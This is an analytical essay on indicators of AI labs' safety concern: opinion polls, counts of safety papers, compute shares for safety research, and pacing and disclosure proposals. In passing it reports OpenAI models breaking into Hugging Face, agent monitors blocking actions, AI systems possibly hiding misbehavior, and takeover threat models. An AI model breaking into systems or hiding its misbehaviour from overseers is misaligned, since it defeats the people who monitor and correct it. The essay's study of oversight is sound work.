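Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has repeatedly asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Almost all of the rise came in the year after ChatGPT's release, and the figure barely changed over the next two years while AI became much more capable. The question covers jobs, privacy and everything else people dislike about AI, so it measures general unease rather than concern about safety.

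YouGov surveyed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 63% thought AI was likely to escape human control. A single poll can't show a trend, but this one was taken eleven months before Coxon's post, so most Americans apparently already thought AI might be deadly before he said so.

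In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. It is odd to keep using a technology that you think will probably destroy humanity. Some respondents may have hardly thought about the question before the survey. Others may be sincerely worried but see nothing they could do about it. Either way, the 53% figure is weak evidence of how they would vote.

To measure importance rather than worry, pollsters may ask an open question, as Gallup does when it asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, or give people a list of issues to rank. Suppose 60% of voters are worried about AI but only 2% name it as the most important problem. A politician would be sensible to say something reassuring about AI but campaign on prices. If the 2% rose to 10%, AI could decide close races even if the share who were worried had not changed. Open questions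 can understate AI's importance, because someone who fears losing their job to AI may answer "unemployment".

People can also think AI is important for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% said building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity rates. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found that at least 71% opposed a data center in their area, a larger share than opposed nuclear plants. These voters give politicians a reason to confront AI companies, but cheaper electricity might satisfy them without any new safety rules.

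### Did the surge last?

Politicians reacted to Coxon within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and in Britain a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. On 13 September Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for urgent action to slow AI down.

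It is harder to tell whether the public stayed interested. View counts can't show this because they can only go up. The fall in searches for "AI" suggests that the peak had passed by mid-October, although some of those searches may have moved to Trump's new term. The best comparison would be a poll about the danger itself, with the same wording in August, September and November. Morning Consult's repeat of Anthropic's questions comes closest for the first two months, but it did not measure fear.

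The midterm elections on 3 November were a better test of how much AI mattered to voters. AI was a newly prominent issue, and candidates of both parties campaigned on it, but they focused mainly on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety ones did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though any bill would still need Trump's signature. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

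So the surge seems to have lasted longer among politicians than among the public. Even its persistence among politicians is hard to attribute to Coxon, since the Democrats won both houses by wide margins and data centers had been unpopular since the spring.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Many critics think that talk of extinction helps AI companies sell their products. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than technology that could wipe out civilization. He thinks the pitch is especially useful before a share offering, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing one. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story.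 Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology responded similarly to an earlier Anthropic warning about self-improving AI, accusing the big companies of jumping on a "hype train".

If these critics mean that the people giving the warnings don't believe them, Coxon is a poor example. He left Anthropic after four months, and its shares vest after six, so he gave up all his equity there. He also left an industry in which Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he could still gain if fear of AI pushed up the price of AI companies in general. But his widely read post called OpenAI irresponsible, which is an unlikely thing to do if he wanted to raise the value of those shares.

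Hubinger and Marks gave up less than Coxon because they kept their jobs. But they took a risk by saying, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, that it couldn't reliably control its future products. The size of that risk depends on how well Anthropic tolerates such criticism, and it had already backed the July petition. Their statements are good evidence of sincerity, though weaker than Coxon's.

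The chief executives are harder to judge because their warnings often align with their interests. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring competitors to adopt tests that it already runs. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." But Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, years before he had a company to promote, so his warnings are probably sincere as well as commercially useful.

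*Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman put off a share offering because he wanted to prioritize safety and alignment first. The delay looks like a costly signal, but five days earlier Nolan had reported that OpenAI's timeline had slipped towards the next year, so he may have given up only a few months, or nothing. On 28 August, OpenAI had also begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, and it told reporters about the model on the day Coxon resigned.

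Serazio says the warnings are part of the sell, "intentional or not", so evidence that Coxon was sincere can't refute him. He would be wrong only if the warnings failed to make customers and investors keener. Anthropic's share offering provides a rough check. Before the September warnings could have had much effect, Nolan reported that the company's valuation might approach $2 trillion. Anthropic went public on 19 November and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Many other things affect a share price, so the valuation might have been lower without the warnings, but there is no sign of a large boost. Anthropic also had less alarming ways to impress investors, and Karpf notes that it was already boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

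## Counting safety papers

People in a lab can become more worried without doing any more safety research. Published papers are one of the few signs of that research that outsiders can count, and several people have done so. Most found rapid growth across the field, but the frontier labs wrote only a small share of the papers.

### The conference count

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (July 2026) counted safety papers among the 55,794 accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covers work on frontier systems and misalignment, so a paper on biased hiring software would go under ethics and fairness.

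The team then sorted the safety papers into 17 topics and scored each paper on a 7-point scale for how central safety was to it. They also searched the full texts for the names of safety organisations and funders, and used a language model to classify each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
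| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figures are partial because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. The number of safety papers will rise, but their share may not change much, since it has been similar at all three conferences.

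The safety share grew about 25-fold, but from a base of only nine papers in 2019. If the model had missed another nine that year, the true increase would be about 12-fold. The growth since 2023, more than fivefold in three years, is more reliable because the paper counts are larger. Researchers submit papers to these conferences months ahead, so even the 2026 figure is too early to show any effect of the July petition or Coxon's resignation.

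Four topics account for 73% of the 2,328 safety papers. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) is the largest, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to make a model fail) has 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has 286.

Some of the topics closest to the fear of losing control of AI hardly appear. The team found 34 papers on scheming and deception, nine on control (preventing a possibly misaligned system from doing damage) and five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them). Only three were about biological risk. Counting conference papers probably makes this work look rarer than it is, because safety researchers publish a lot of it as preprints, reports and blog posts.

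Most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the team's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could get had such a link. The number of papers without one rose from four to 804, which is about 85% of the total increase. The team thinks it missed around 10% of affiliations, too few to change this result.

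According to the list of organisations, Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three labs contributed to at most 10% of the total, and DeepMind led 42 of its 107. The conference count is good evidence that academics have taken up AI safety, but it could have risen nearly as fast even if nobody at a frontier lab had become more concerned.

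### What counts as a safety paper

A larger study from November 2026 found a similar trend. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including conferences on language processing and AI ethics, to see whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. They found that it almost never does. They defined safety research as work on understanding very capable AI systems, aligning them and making them secure, to prevent misuse, loss of control and other routes to catastrophe.

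A language model screened the papers in two passes. The first kept borderline papers and produced 3,172 candidates for the safety class. The second used more detailed instructions and removed papers in which safety was only a minor point, leaving 2,182. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

That is very close to the 6.1% in the July count for 2025, but the two counts are not fully independent. About 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers came from the same three conferences. Both teams also used DeepSeek models and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes, so they could easily have made the same mistakes.

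Silva and Oduro also published their rules for borderline cases, which show how much the total depends on definitions. Protecting an image classifier against malicious inputs counts as reliability, but protecting a chatbot against them counts as safety. A researcher who switched from image classifiers to chatbots along with the rest of the field would start producing safety papers without becoming more worried about AI. Some of the growth since 2020 probably came from such switches. Interpretability counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even when the researchers studied a toy model. Interpretability papers make up 35% of the safety papers, so a stricter rule could remove up to a third of the total.

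An earlier study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), used a broader definition of safety that included explainability and the robustness of all kinds of models. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of these safety papers in their own collection, and only 27% met their narrower definition. The figure for ethics papers was 81%, so the disagreement is mainly about safety. Despite this, the overall shares were almost the same, with Roytburg and Miller classing 2.8% of their papers as purely about safety, and Silva and Oduro 3.1%.

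The trend can depend on the definition too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to count papers on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness and explainability as well as safety and security. The number rose 19% in 2025, to 1,521, but these papers made up around 8% of those at the big general conferences, a share that had been flat since 2019. A reader could conclude from that share that research priorities have barely moved, but from the July count that they have changed enormously. Both results could be right if safety papers partly replaced papers on fairness or explainability. A keyword list may also miss papers that use newer terms.

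The narrower definitions are more useful for tracking safety concern, but they are still broad enough that a paper on how a toy model does arithmetic could qualify.

### The labs' own publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) examines what three labs publish on their own websites. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, and counted it as safety if the estimate for safety was above 50%. He then fitted a trend line for each lab.

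The share of papers about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke most, and he concluded that the company's reputation for safety mostly dates from around 2023. He thought someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally. This is hard to reconcile with the July petition, where Anthropic's signing rate was about three times OpenAI's.

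Finke thought the biggest fault of his analysis was that it counts every publication equally. A paper in DeepMind's index may be a routine result, while OpenAI seems to reserve its blog for work it considers important. He also suggested that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before, while the people who build its products have started to publish more. In the LessWrong version of *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, he added that the labs' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, and that his measure has a dubious connection to what he wants to know.

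A reader there found a more serious problem. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. The reader listed 15 examples, nearly all of them safety research. If Anthropic's main site had 30 posts in a year, 12 of them about safety, the safety share would be 40%. Adding 15 safety posts from the other blog would raise it to 60%. The alignment blog is newer than the main research page, so leaving it out would mostly lower the safety share in recent years, which could explain some or all of the decline. Finke agreed that he would have to redo the count. Until someone does, his result for Anthropic is very weak evidence that safety became less of a priority there.

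*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. It divided credit for each paper among the authors' institutions, so OpenAI gets half a paper if two of the four authors work there. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to bias. This fits growing concern about safety better than anything in the conference count, because it is about the labs' own research. But the study counts fine-tuning and training on human feedback as alignment, and labs also have commercial reasons to work on those.

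### Papers with two purposes

Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers can make it less willing to help build a weapon, but also more helpful and pleasant, which brings in customers. A paper on improving this training belongs to both safety and capability research, but the July and November counts put each paper in a single class, and Finke rounded his model's probabilities to a yes or no. The problem resembles safetywashing, except that the researchers may be open about having two goals.

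Silva and Oduro count a paper in full if safety is at least as important as its other goals. They had a second language model repeat a sample of the work, and the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first pass. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to the paper, which is only moderately better than chance because most papers pass that test. One of the researchers reviewed the 34 disagreements about centrality and sided with the original model in 29. That is reassuring about the original model, but centrality was still the least reliable judgment in the study, and it is the one that matters most for papers with two purposes.

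### Research that stays inside the lab

Another reader told Finke that frontier labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, though many still publish safety work. Finke had expected successful results to come out after about six months, which may be optimistic because a lab's internal review can stop a paper altogether. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) describes a tougher review that DeepMind had introduced by April 2025, along with a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers.

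If labs hold back capability research more than safety research, safety makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research. Suppose a lab finishes 100 papers in one year, 20 of them about safety, and 250 the next year, 40 of them about safety. The number of safety papers has doubled, but their share has fallen from 20% to 16%. If the lab published everything in the first year but kept 150 capability papers secret in the second, outsiders would see 40 safety papers out of 100 and conclude that the share had doubled to 40%.

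| | Safety papers | Other papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, all published | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Second year, all research | 40 | 210 | 16% |
| Second year, published research | 40 | 60 | 40% |

The bias could also go the other way, because labs may suppress embarrassing safety findings. Safety researchers Finke knows at DeepMind told him they were finding it harder to get permission to publish. Secrecy about capabilities probably biases the count more, since competitors can copy a better training method, but nobody outside the labs can check this.

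### Good papers and useless ones

A count gives the same weight to a paper that changes how every lab trains its models and to one that nobody uses. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read those it was confident were about safety. The creator judged most of the papers in the database insubstantial and thought that academics had written them mainly to advance their careers. The creator, a former trader, had been in the field for about a month, so this impression is weak evidence. But a field growing this fast plausibly attracts people who are more interested in publishing than in preventing a catastrophe.

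The team behind the July count considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk but dropped the idea because language models judge this badly and people's judgments can contradict each other. Citations are easier to collect, and the labs look more important by citations than by paper counts. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Some of those citations may be due to the labs' fame or their access to the best models.

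Finke suggests weighting papers by their number of authors, which would at least distinguish a weekend project from a year's work by thirty people. The count would still omit all of a lab's unpublished work. A lab could settle the question by publishing how many of its researchers work on safety and how much compute they get.

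## How much computing power goes to safety

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given figures for the compute they devote to safety. OpenAI promised 20% in 2023. In August 2026 it said that new safety monitoring was adding about 20%, and a month later Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. These figures can't be compared directly because each is a share of a different total. Anthropic's could be the largest if all three were measured against the same total.

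### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to align superintelligence. According to the economist Li Gan in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

The words "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023, so the promised compute became a smaller part of the lab as the lab grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute at the time and doubled its total every year:

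| July | Total compute | Pledged compute | Pledge as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2024 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 2025 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 2026 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 2027 | 1,600 | 20 | 1.25% |

"Over four years" is also ambiguous. In the table, it means that 20 units would run for the whole period. OpenAI could instead have meant a fixed quantity of computing spread over the four years, or about 5 units at a time. The share would then have fallen to about 0.6% by July 2026.

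Fortune, citing about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team, reported in May 2024 that the team's compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The sources also said that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20%. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

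These reports cover only the first ten months, so OpenAI could have delivered most of the compute later, to other researchers. Outsiders would have had trouble checking, since the pledge didn't state the total in chips or list what would count towards it. A public promise constrains a company only if people can tell when the company breaks it, so this one was a weaker signal than it seemed in 2023.

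### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published its figure on 17 September 2026, days after Amodei's essay on pacing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its compute. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that the company chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

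According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July went to safety research. The safety share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only research and development done by AI.

Anthropic describes these as conservative estimates. They exclude work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse. If a lab used 6% of its research compute for work that only improves safety and 14% for work that improves both, it could honestly report either 6% or 20%. Readers can't tell from the published figure how much of Anthropic's compute goes to work that improves both.

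The estimate is also rough. Gan notes that it relies on "best-effort labels" for a single week, and a lab's use of compute can change a lot from week to week. If a training run that used half of all research compute ended and the lab left those chips idle the next week, the safety share would double from 6% to 12% without any extra safety work. The week ended before the petition of 28 July, so the figure can serve as a baseline. If Anthropic repeats the measurement over several weeks with the same labels, the results could show whether the concern its staff expressed that summer changed how it uses its chips.

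Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure overall effort. A researcher can learn a good deal about deception from a small model, but training the world's most capable model takes an enormous amount of compute. Both numbers could be right, but the 12% may be the better guide to effort, because an AI agent doing research is more like a staff member than a training run is.

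Anthropic's other measures suggest that the work around that 6% is changing quickly. By August 2026, its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise, which is the second-highest level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

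To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. Both could miss the same things, so the steep rise is more trustworthy than the exact figure of 26%.

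Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. A monitor that checks actions before agents take them had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to a person. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses many of their dangerous actions. Either way, Anthropic has built a large oversight system, most of which would not appear in a count of safety research.

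### The cost of monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work after its models broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it.

The share of OpenAI's total compute that goes to monitoring depends on how much work counts as riskiest. If the system covers a tenth of OpenAI's compute, every 100 units of work need 2 extra units for monitoring, or about 2% of the new total. If it covers half, every 100 units need 10 extra, or about 9% of the new total.

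None of this would count as safety research. A monitor can stop a misaligned agent from doing damage, but it doesn't make the next model better aligned, although researchers may learn from what it catches. As a sign of concern, however, monitoring has an advantage over the 2023 pledge, because OpenAI has to keep it running for as long as it does the risky work, and the computing power required grows with that work. The company also has a commercial reason to run the monitors, since it could lose customers and perhaps face lawsuits after another break-in. That makes the monitoring somewhat weaker evidence of worry about catastrophe, but the monitors may be just as useful.

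### Converting to a share of all compute

To convert Anthropic's 6% into a share of its total compute, we need to know how much of that compute goes to research. Gan finds partial evidence in the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, compute for paying customers was at most 27% of the company's compute spending, so at least 73% went elsewhere. If all of that 73% had gone to research, safety research would have taken 6% of it, or about 4.4% of the total.

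The 73% also covers free users and the company's internal use of its own models, so the research share could be lower. If free users and non-research use took 15 of the 73 points, safety research would be about 3.5% of the total. The 73% also includes some safety work, and it measures dollars over half a year, whereas the 6% measures compute over one week. So 4.4% is a reasonable approximation, but it isn't precise to a tenth of a percentage point.

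| Figure | Share of what? | Rough share of all the lab's compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | Compute secured by July 2023 | 2.5% by July 2026, if total compute doubled every year and OpenAI delivered in full |
| Anthropic's safety research, July 2026 | Research and development compute in one week | About 4.4%, if everything outside paying customers was research |
| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | The work that the system covers | About 2%, if it covers a tenth of all compute |

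On these assumptions, the smallest of the three headline figures becomes the largest. I would not rank the two companies on this basis, because two of the three rows depend on guesses about OpenAI. Applying Anthropic's 6% to OpenAI would also be a guess. Gan collects estimates that put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but the share of that research that goes to safety could be quite different from Anthropic's.

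### A constant share of a growing total

According to Gan, Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, and $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026. That is a doubling about every six months. If safety research had received 4.4% in both quarters, its compute would have risen from about $61 million to $245 million. If its share had fallen by half over the year, from 4.4% to 2.2%, it would still have had twice as much to spend. (Nobody has published the share for 2025, so these are illustrations.)

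A safety researcher at Anthropic could therefore say that the team has far more compute than a year ago, a critic could say that safety's share has not grown, and both would be right. The extra compute helps most with experiments that need a fixed amount and least with those that have to use the newest model, which need more compute as models grow.

The baseline of Gan's model assumes that safety progress depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. Half of that progress needs no dedicated compute, for example because a lab learns from studying models it has already released. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up progress by only about a fifth. These are assumptions, but some form of diminishing returns is plausible. This is another reason to interpret a rising share cautiously, since a lab that doubles its share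 has probably not doubled its progress.

### Audited disclosures

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants labs to publish figures like Anthropic's regularly and have outsiders check them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes this as the first step towards pacing. A lab that has agreed to slow down could then show its rivals and the public what percentage of its compute goes to AI research.

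Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how it would work:

1. The lab logs every job on its chips, recording how many chip-hours it used, who or what started it, and which models, code or data it involved.
2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the lab estimates how much compute sat idle.
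3. It publishes the allocation, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its likely errors, and descriptions of about 30 projects from outside capabilities research. Those projects are a random sample, weighted by compute.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The proposal comes with two example allocations, one for a lab at full speed and one for a lab that has moved compute away from capabilities:

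| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 66% | 20% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the first column, other research takes 4 of the 70 points that go to research, or just under 6%, very close to Anthropic's figure. In the second, it takes 11 of 31 points, or about 35%. Its share of research has grown sixfold, while its compute has less than tripled. If the lab had left other research at 4 points and only cut capabilities work, its share would still have risen to about 17%. Disclosing the whole allocation is therefore much more useful than disclosing a single percentage.

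The proposal mainly aims to slow AI down, so in the example most of the compute taken from capabilities goes to customers and only a small part goes to safety research. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any given detail.

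Sorting jobs into safety and capabilities work may be the hardest step. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and admit they can't give a crisp definition. As with Anthropic's figure, a lab gets no credit for the safety benefit. The rule suits a plan to slow progress, which has to count everything that speeds progress up. It is less suitable for measuring concern, since a worried lab may do a lot of work that serves both purposes.

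The other category doesn't measure safety either, because it can include unrelated research. A study of how people use chatbots at work might have almost no effect on capabilities, so it would be counted with research on deceptive models. The random sample of 30 projects could help, because readers could judge how many were about safety. But with only 30 projects, the estimate would be imprecise. If 15 were about safety, the true share of compute spent on safety could easily be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

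Labs would also have to change how they account for compute. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the registration statement Gan quotes. Its July estimate shows that it can roughly sort compute by workload, and Anthropic says the outside evaluators it plans to embed will monitor these measures. Gan also notes that the White House accord of September 2026 requires auditors but doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research. An auditor could therefore approve a lab's controls without checking how much compute goes to that research.

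### Staff numbers and other measures

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) include compute among 14 measures for tracking how AI takes over AI research and whether oversight keeps up. They think companies could track three fairly easily: the number of researchers, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labor. Outsiders could estimate the first two from public sources. Because compute and capital figures are commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public.

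Staff numbers avoid one weakness of the compute figures. Anthropic says safety research needs relatively little compute, so a lab could give safety 6% of its chips but 15% of its researchers. A lab also can't easily reverse its hiring from one week to the next, so a headcount on any given day is more informative than a one-week sample of compute. Staff are still hard to sort, because one person can work on both kinds of research. Chan and colleagues also suggest recording how researchers spend their time, which would partly solve this but takes more effort.

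Headcount is becoming less informative because people now do a smaller share of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and 900 capability researchers. If agents add six hours to each hour of a capability researcher's work but only three to each hour of a safety researcher's, safety gets 400 of every 6,700 hours, or about 6%, even though it has 10% of the staff.

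The gap could also reverse if safety researchers made more use of agents. Chan and colleagues want companies to measure the gap by testing AI on both kinds of research and surveying staff. They worry that safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehavior. An agent can check whether it has made a program run faster, but it may have no reliable test of whether it has made a model honest.

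More agents also mean more output for people to check. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. So a lab could hire many more safety researchers and still examine a smaller fraction of its research than before. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together, so that each compensates for weaknesses in the others.

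### How much do people think labs should spend?

In a 2024 article in Science, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They argued that this work should receive funding comparable to that for capabilities, and estimated that only 1–3% of AI papers were about safety. This is a reason to spend much more, but it doesn't explain why the minimum should be a third rather than a quarter or a half. The target also covers ethical use, which includes work on harms such as bias, and because it is a share of budgets, it counts salaries as well as chips.

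Counting staff spending as well as compute could make a visible difference. Suppose a lab spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on research staff, and safety gets 6% of the compute and 15% of the staff spending. Safety would receive $780 million, or 7.8% of the budget. The lab would be closer to the target than its compute share suggests, but still far below it.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls for a quarter of compute to go to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and for a larger share as they improve further. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The pseudonymous ptd bases the 25% on nuclear power, where, by ptd's low-end estimate, safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital costs.

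The 205 appears to come from a comparison of damages. ptd puts the damage from the worst nuclear disaster, Chernobyl, at $700 billion, and the damage from what is arguably the worst AI attack so far at $3–6 billion. ptd also assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. The 36 points from 169 to 205 would then make AI about 150 times as dangerous, which raises the $3–6 billion to roughly $440–880 billion. ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate.

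The nuclear comparison is weak for another reason. Engineers know how to build a containment dome, and regulators can require one whatever it costs, but nobody knows how to align a superintelligence at any price. We can therefore learn little from the share that nuclear plants spend on safety about how much would be enough for AI. ptd says that 25% is not enough, and chose it because companies might accept it and it could set a precedent.

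The two targets may require nearly the same share of a lab's compute. If 73% of a lab's compute goes to research, a third of its research compute is about 24% of the total. To meet either target, Anthropic would have to raise the share it reported more than fivefold.

That compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan's model gives a sense of how much taking it from research would slow a lab down. The model starts with a lab that devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and that takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Total compute doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it gets. If the lab raised safety to 25% by cutting capability research to 30%, research would run at about 77% of its former pace at any given level of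 capability and total compute. By my calculation from Gan's formula, the lab would finish about three months late, because its growing stock of chips would make up for part of the loss. This calculation doesn't measure how much the change would reduce the risk, but a lab that believed these numbers and still refused to make the change would show how highly it values a three-month lead.

Other proposals set no fixed share. IFP, a US think tank, would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and at what threshold. If a lab crossed the threshold, policy would encourage it to move compute and talent from that research to new applications or to work that makes automation safer. This avoids an arbitrary percentage and requires little of labs while the risk is low. But someone has to set the threshold in advance, and labs have to act on it when they cross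 it.

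## Promises to pause, and their revision

Anthropic set thresholds of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised not to train or release a dangerous model until it had adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, five months before the petition and seven months before Dario Amodei called on labs to slow down. Anthropic therefore made it easier to keep training and releasing models in the same year that its staff and leaders said the most about the danger.

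### How a safety framework works

A safety framework usually has four parts. The lab names a capability that would make a model dangerous, called the threshold. It tests its models for that capability. It describes the safeguards that a model past the threshold needs. It commits to a consequence if the safeguards aren't ready, usually holding back the model or stopping its development. Anthropic (2026) calls these conditional, or "if-then", commitments.

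One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. A model that crossed this threshold needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, which included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic activated this level in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. It thinks it built better classifiers because it had to comply with its own policy.

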